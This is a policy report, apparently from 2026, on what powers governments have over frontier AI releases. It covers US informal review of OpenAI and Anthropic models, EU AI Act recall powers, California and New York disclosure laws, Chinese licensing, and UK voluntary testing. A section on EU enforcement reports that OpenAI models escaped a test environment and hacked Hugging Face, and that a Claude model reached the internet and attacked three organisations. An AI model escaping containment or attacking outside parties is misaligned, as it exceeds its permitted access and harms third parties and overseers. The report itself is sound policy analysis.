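OpenAI said in the first week of June that it would comply with the new order, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. By the company's account, which the Center for American Progress quotes, it showed the government its launch plans and the models' capabilities, and the government asked it to start with a limited preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI began the preview on June 26. CEO Sam Altman introduced this as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

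Officials asked for more than the order provides. The framework didn't exist yet, since the agencies had until August 1 to design it. More importantly, the order's 30 days apply before partners receive a model, whereas OpenAI had been planning to release straight to the public. The order assumes a partner stage but doesn't require one. Officials asked OpenAI to add that stage and didn't specify how long it should last.

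The request delayed the open launch by at least 12 days. The delay was minor for OpenAI and much shorter than the 30 days in the order or the 90 in the draft. The request is still the clearest public example of government leverage without a legal instrument, because Altman disclosed what the company would otherwise have done.

It is much less clear what officials learned or required in those 12 days. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the government had hired no experts and done no preparatory work. He described an opaque, "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approved, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Khan might be expected to be critical of the administration that replaced the one he advised, but his description fits later reporting. A month later, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final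 framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the exact review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. "Green light" is Axios' phrase, and it might mean that an official gave permission or only that nobody had any further objections. The difference mattered little to OpenAI because it had chosen to wait for an answer.

### Who chose the first users?

OpenAI said that it had shared the names of its preview partners with the government. Others described a stronger government role. PYMNTS described the partners as companies "approved by the administration", and *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026), an assessment by a geopolitical-risk firm, described them as entities that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI acknowledged only sharing the names, which gives the government less power than checking the list or deciding who is on it.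 A company has reasons to play down how much it let officials decide.

There is no such doubt in Anthropic's case, because Lutnick's letter of the same day named the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Officials were influencing who could use the strongest models of two rival companies at the same time, and they relied on export law in one case and only a request in the other.

In early July the government and the companies were negotiating a more regular arrangement. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the planned standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could have access to advanced models, a question that had become part of the negotiations over release.

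Officials have a decent public-interest reason to take part in this choice. If a model can find software flaws, defenders benefit from having it before attackers do. The order directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure get AI security tools, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. A developer choosing alone might favor its largest customers, which are unlikely to include rural hospitals.

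But early access is also valuable to whoever gets it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while releasing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It worries that officials could do this in secret, because they have not published the criteria or the names.

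### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework in time for the August 1 deadline, and an official confirmed this to the press (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when the legal site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* about it (Conner, 2026).

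Some of the secrecy is easy to justify. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the agency most. These reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret, because the government could publish how long a review lasts, who decides and how it selects partners without revealing the test questions.

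The secrecy is also uneven. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the rules. A small developer planning to release open weights has the most to gain from knowing the threshold in advance, since it can't withdraw the model afterwards. But it would have to approach the government without knowing the terms on which its larger rivals deal with the same officials.

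Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic gave both British and American testers access to Fable 5 before launch. If the framework restricts such sharing, the US government has gained some control over which models the UK's AI Security Institute can test, and the institute may have to ask the US government as well as the developer for access.

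### The autumn releases

On September 1 OpenAI said it would soon release Astra, a model in its GPT-6 generation, to the general public. It said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In June the restriction had applied to all of GPT-5.6, but with Astra OpenAI planned to hold back only the dangerous capabilities and sell the rest, much as Anthropic had done when it split one model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This arrangement gives the security agencies most of what they want from a partner stage and costs the developer far less than restricting the whole model.

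The Astra plan is weak evidence of government leverage. "Critical" is the highest risk category in the 2025 text of OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, so the company had a reason to restrict the model regardless of officials' views. It may also have expected a request like the one in June and acted first. Once a government has made its preferences clear, it may not need to repeat them, which leaves outside observers with no request to cite as evidence.

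Publicly, the administration was moving toward self-regulation. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding." Under the accord, companies are to have four levels of checks on their work, among them evaluators from outside and a board that oversees safety independently. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Five days later Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

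VandeHei (2026) gives a very different account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of December 6. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he rather approves of it. "Pulled back" could refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but "rejected" would be new, because it implies that officials have refused a release and the developer has accepted the refusal.

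VandeHei doesn't name the models or his sources, so his claim deserves less weight than the GPT-5.6 case, in which the developer itself confirmed the request. His claim also can't be matched to any of the season's other major models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Without a published framework or a statement from the developer, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies tested a model for 30 days or never saw it.

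### Why would a company say yes?

The most obvious reason for a company to agree is fear of something worse, which officials would not need to threaten explicitly. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the export-control order against Anthropic. Anthropic had argued when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A 12-day limited preview harms a company much less than losing a product worldwide at 90 minutes' notice, even if a court might eventually have ruled in the company's favor.

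The government is also a customer. Companies that want to supply classified systems will negotiate with overlapping groups of officials for years, and a reputation for being difficult could cost them more than two weeks of sales. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its contract for classified work with the Pentagon one day after the government acted against Anthropic over the terms of a similar contract. OpenAI had therefore seen twice in a few months what happened to a competitor that held out.

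Cooperation also has some direct benefits. A developer that takes part learns whether its model is above the classified threshold, and perhaps how the NSA tests for it, which helps it plan the next model. The order also created a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, which gives a developer somewhere to send flaws if its model finds thousands of them.

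A developer might also hope that review protects it from blame. If criminals later use the model in a serious attack, the developer can say that federal experts examined it first, which could help with the public and possibly with a jury. But review doesn't protect the developer from the government. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 even though federal testers had examined it before launch.

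A company may also comply because it agrees with the request. Anthropic and OpenAI had both provided for staged access before the order. If a developer already planned to give partners early access, a government request may change only which partners get it and when. Counting all cooperation as leverage would therefore exaggerate the government's power.

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing because they think the formally voluntary review works as a permission requirement. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. It concedes that no single step amounts to a licence but argues that together they do. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar view on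 the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would really be an involuntary preapproval regime, and thought the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this.

The table compares the usual parts of a licensing system with the text of the order and with events.

| Part of a licensing system | In the order | In practice |
|---|---|---|
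| Duty to apply | None | OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before launch |
| Known criteria | A classified threshold | Framework still unpublished in mid-October |
| Power to refuse | None | OpenAI waited for a reported green light; VandeHei reports rejections of unnamed models |
| Penalty for going ahead anyway | None | No public case before a launch; export controls after Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 |
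| Protection once approved | None | Recall of Fable 5 despite earlier government access |
| Right of appeal | No enforceable rights | No public case |

Formally, the order states that officials have no approval to give. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. It expects that courts would quickly block a permit system without such backing. On this view, the July 8 "green light" had no legal effect, and OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 but made a business decision not to.

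This is correct about the law, but the critics' claim is about how companies behave. A court can stop an unlawful permit system only if somebody sues, and a developer that has agreed to a request has no order to challenge. Anthropic has been willing to fight the Pentagon in court, but it didn't sue over the export-control order on Fable 5, which was much firmer than a request. Officials also don't always use the language of voluntary cooperation. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "approve" Fable 5.

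There is no known case of a developer declining a request for review before release and launching anyway. If that developer suffered no consequences, the review would be voluntary in the ordinary sense, but if the Commerce Department promptly sent it a letter, the critics would be right. Anthropic's refusal in June is the closest case and supports the critics, but it concerned a model already on the market and a specific safeguard that researchers had bypassed. Officials might react less strongly to a company that only declined to add a partner stage.

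On present evidence, "de facto licensing" describes the treatment of the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models in June and July 2026 fairly well, but it fits the market as a whole less well. Developers whose models fall below the cyber threshold have no reason to wait for government review, and the order does not restrict developers' internal use of their models. If other reporters confirm the rejections that VandeHei describes, the critics will have most of the proof they need that the review amounts to licensing.

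The term may even make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Holders of an ordinary licence usually know what they had to show, how long the decision could take and what would justify revoking it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which leave companies uncertain even when they want to comply. Two June analyses describe how the order could lead to a more regular system. Ropes & Gray warned that its review windows and partner tier could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the possibility of a more regular system. It reads section 3(c) as ruling out an "FDA for AI," a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it considers a benchmark that can detect a dangerous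 model to be the foundation such a regulator would need, and a stronger one than President Biden's 2023 order provided.

### The cryptography request

In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The request was unrelated to a launch date. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

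VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), eight large technology companies backed the call.

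OpenAI and Anthropic answered on December 5 with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption.

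They announced no pause and instead described testing their models' cryptographic abilities as good practice, because early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Together, these points amount to a polite argument against granting the reported request.

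Anthropic's conduct that week supports the same conclusion. Caputo and colleagues recount that on November 30 it announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, although outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The NSA had reportedly made its request some weeks earlier. Anthropic may have finished the work before then, and the joint statement says the work was unrelated to the weaknesses that had alarmed the government. Still, the company evidently didn't think it had agreed to stop publishing on cryptography.

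So the government may have got secrecy and consultation without getting the pause, and it is hard to attribute even those to pressure. Security researchers routinely withhold the details of unfixed flaws, and both companies say they told the government about the weaknesses promptly. They might have restricted access without any request. The new safeguards are more relevant to release, since they affect what the companies' commercial models will do for customers, but the companies had their own reasons to add those too.

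In his response, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that it was critical for frontier companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord," according to Caputo and colleagues. He did not cite a legal power. The accord is a one-page pledge that is only morally binding, so he could appeal to it but not enforce it. Executive Order 14409 would not have helped much either. It covers government access to models and the choice of early users, but does not cover which research a developer may do with its own unreleased models.

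The facts are still in dispute. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Two days later the NSA pushed back against the reports, as Barrett (2026) recorded in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. If the agency made no such request, the companies' restrictions are little evidence of its influence. If it did, the request was much harder to secure than a delayed launch. A company that pauses research while its rivals continue may fall behind permanently, whereas a postponed product can still be sold after the delay. Officials can also see at once whether a company has launched a model, but they can check whether its researchers have stopped working on a problem only if the company gives them access.

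## What do existing AI laws let authorities order?

Among the laws written specifically for AI, only the European Union's and China's let an authority keep a model away from the public. The EU can also order a developer to withdraw a released model and fine the developer for refusing, but by early December 2026 the European Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. California can demand information and penalise missing or false reports, and New York will soon be able to do the same. The British institute that tests frontier models has no legal power to demand anything. None of these laws gives an authority clear power to stop a company from training a model, so a group of American nonprofits has asked a California court to do so.

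### What the EU demands of the strongest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build on them. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and allows the developer to argue that its model doesn't belong in the group. A company usually knows its computing budget before a training run starts, so the Commission may hear about a model long before launch. But notification doesn't start a waiting period, and the developer doesn't need approval to launch.

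The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists the duties. A developer must test its model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that spells out these duties. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though the Commission can later dispute that judgement.

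These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market got two more years. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement against model developers began on schedule. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's announcement, reports that the Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems whose maker built the underlying model. The office can therefore examine both a company's chatbot and the company's model behind it.

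### From a question to a recall

The Commission's main powers over model developers are in four articles of the Act:

- The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, and appoint outside experts to do the work.
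- The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.
- The European Commission's *Article 101* lets it fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a recall request under Article 93, so the recall power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the terms presumably mean much the same for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also disables what customers already have. Both measures would apply only to the EU market, and they could not retrieve published weights.

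Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A recall only has to meet the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this lets the Commission recall a model more easily than it can demand a new safeguard. A court would probably reject that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but no case has tested it.

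The EU's rules on access to AI models are unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to require access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission's evaluators can ask for everything the developer's employees can see, and can require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do. By contrast, US Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to give access.

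The same regulation contains the closest thing in EU law to an emergency block. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It must show urgency due to a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. In principle, the Commission therefore cannot use this power against a dangerous model from a fully compliant developer, but the duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that it could present many dangerous launches as breaches.

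This power may also be vulnerable to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that keeping a model off the market is a new power rather than a procedural detail. The regulation's introductory recitals don't mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the suspected breach that led to the order. PPC Land, a trade news site, pointed out the interim measures clause in the draft, and the Commission kept it in the final text.

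Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also ask to see the evidence in the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies have reason to prefer this procedure to the 90 minutes that the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June, but it is much slower when a regulator wants to stop an imminent launch.

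### Has the EU used these powers?

The AI Office prefers to start with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the company. These began in 2025 and continued after August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de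 sécurité*.

On September 11, after two AI incidents over the summer, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was answering a question about an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other incident, Anthropic said, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

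*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed in October that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Press reports date the requests about the two incidents to October, so these may be a second round after the August 24 requests.

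*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. That was more than seven weeks after Virkkunen's statement, and both companies had launched new flagship models in the meantime. There is no public sign that the Commission delayed either launch. It may have influenced the launches in its private dialogues, but neither it nor the companies have said so.

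The Commission can also use laws that were not written for AI models. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That law applies to Grok because X offers it on a large platform, so the Commission could not use it against a model that a developer sells only to businesses.

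### Does the Act apply before launch?

The investigations may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Scannell and the official from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

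If an escaped model had never been on sale, Scannell's reading fits the definition better. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duties never covered anything before launch. One way to reconcile the two is to read the duties as beginning when a model reaches the market but then covering how the developer handled risks while building it. On that reading, the Commission could examine the earlier tests only after a launch. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which suggests that the company thought the Act might apply, though it may just have been cautious.

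The outcome matters more for control over releases than any fine does. If the Commission wins, it can question a developer about models that only the developer's staff use, and perhaps demand changes before release. Otherwise, it would have power over a model mainly after launch, when withdrawing it would disrupt customers.

### What the American states can ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Center Forward (2026), a policy group, lists its main parts as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reports, and whistleblower protection. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

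A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

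These rules can delay a release in only two ways. First, a developer can't lawfully launch a model until its report is ready, so a company that is behind on testing might need a few more days or weeks. Second, a developer must follow its own framework. If the framework says it won't release a model with a certain dangerous ability until safeguards are in place, releasing it anyway breaks state law. But the company wrote the framework and can revise it, and the $1 million penalty for breaking the law is very small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

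Incident reports have even less direct effect because they arrive after something has gone wrong. They are useful because an official with stronger powers may read them, or because they contradict the company's public statements. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a private report could become evidence in a later case. Publicity can also change a company's plans, but the state doesn't control its timing or how customers react.

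Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York's legislature originally passed a much stricter bill, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar prohibition and would have let the attorney general seek a court order to enforce it. Both states came close to giving authorities the power to block releases, but then settled for requiring disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic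 and International Studies, finds that, across the states up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

In 2026, a bill on AI developers drew nearly unanimous support from Illinois lawmakers despite a threat from President Trump. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts saw it as a step toward making developers more accountable for their products. The vote was bipartisan even though Trump's party was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

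California's strongest leverage over a model release comes from the attorney general's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which rested on the state's power to supervise charities, not on SB 53. The state has no comparable leverage over Anthropic or Google, because no charity controls either company.

### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Two attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws failed in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and House Republicans later dropped a plan to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill, according to DC Journal. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep them. An executive order can't repeal a state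 statute, so the laws stand unless Congress or a court acts.

*US States Move Forward With AI Laws* reports that most states are now regulating AI in some form, despite Trump's opposition. The administration still wants a single federal framework, and some federal bills under discussion would override parts of the state laws.

Pre-emption would mainly reduce what state officials know, since neither California's nor New York's frontier law lets them block a release. The loss could still be serious if Congress did not replace those laws, because no federal statute requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework or routinely report incidents. Federal agencies can investigate under general laws, but only when they decide to open an inquiry. On October 14, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents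 about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relays.

### China requires permission before a public launch

China has the clearest power to delay a release. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers any chatbot for the general public. The company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself. The service can't open until the filing goes through, so the filing works as a licence.

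The tests mostly cover a model's answers. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on topics such as subversion, discrimination and commercial secrets. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it is supposed to refuse and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. These tests don't measure whether a model can find flaws in software, which is the concern behind the American order.

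Requiring approval can greatly affect when a product launches. Baidu, a Chinese search company, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not decide alone when to open it to everyone. It did so on August 31, when the regulator approved the first group of services. The regulator did not cause all of the five-month delay, since the rules took effect only in mid-August.

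After a service launches in China, the regulator can demand explanations of the model's training data and algorithms. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. The rules exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the Chinese public. It is less clear how they apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights, because downloading a file may not count as using a service.

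On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could therefore keep serving foreign customers from servers in China, but might need a licence to install the same model in a data centre in Singapore. The US Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, by contrast, did cover hosted access.

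The draft could also give China a say over whether its developers publish new open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, but future open-source exports would still need a licence, through a simplified process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Nobody yet knows how often officials would refuse licences. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

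### Britain tests by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it power over developers. It tests models under voluntary agreements, so each company decides whether to give it access, to which version and for how long. The institute can't require changes or delay a launch.

The institute's early experience shows the weakness of this arrangement. Leading companies had promised in 2023 to give Britain early access to their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Cooperation then improved. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 British testers examined Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released it.

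Companies give the institute access partly because its specialists find weaknesses that their own staff miss, which developers can fix before criminals find them. This gives the institute some influence over safeguards, but that influence depends on the company wanting the help. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models. A legal right of access would matter most in a dispute, when a company has the strongest reason to refuse testers.

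### Can a court order developers to stop?

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other US nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

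This law is broad, and a court that finds a practice unfair or unlawful can issue an injunction, an order to stop. A company that defied one would be in contempt of court, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than a $1 million penalty. An injunction could also apply to training, where the AI laws give officials the least power. If the nonprofits won, they would therefore have more control over development than any of the regulators above.

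Private plaintiffs face serious obstacles under this law. They must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice, but each group would still have to prove that it had done so. The companies can argue that a risk of future catastrophe is not a present business practice, and that their leaders were being candid rather than unfair when they warned of it. Judges also sometimes decline such cases when the remedy would require them to make complicated economic policy, and deciding how capable an AI model may become would require that.

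Another nonprofit has filed a narrower suit against OpenAI in the same city, and it may have better odds. It alleges that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The court would have to decide whether one past event broke an existing law, which courts do routinely. If the nonprofit wins, the ruling might only change how OpenAI contains its tests, but containment rules can also slow development.

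### Powers by jurisdiction

The table shows what public authorities can do under the laws and arrangements described here. It leaves out private lawsuits.

| Jurisdiction | Demand information | Delay a release | Block a release | Recall a model | Fine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, including access to weights | Yes, through interim measures or a restriction | Yes, but interim measures need urgency and a suspected breach | Yes, in the EU market; never used | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
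| California (SB 53) | Yes, through set reports | Only until the transparency report is ready | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Yes, through set reports | No waiting period | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government (no frontier AI statute) | Under general laws such as consumer protection | By request | Through export controls, on doubtful authority | Through export controls; used once | Under general laws |
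| China | Yes | Yes, until the filing goes through | Yes, for public services | Yes, by suspending the service | Yes, under cybersecurity and data laws |
| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | By consent | No | No | No | No |

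## Can a government customer dictate the terms of use?

A government customer can refuse to buy a model on the vendor's terms. In September 2026 a US appeals court also let the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work for insisting on its terms. Those terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic kept them despite the exclusion, and even after President Trump told every federal agency to drop its products. The Pentagon got most of what it wanted from Anthropic's competitors instead.

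### How a contract term became a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts what happened next in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of the facts. (Court papers call the Pentagon the Department of War, a name the administration adopted in 2025.)

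Anthropic's usage policy, its contractual list of forbidden uses, was looser for the Pentagon than for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the department asked for an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, regardless of the vendor's policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

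On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all vendors, instructing the department in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

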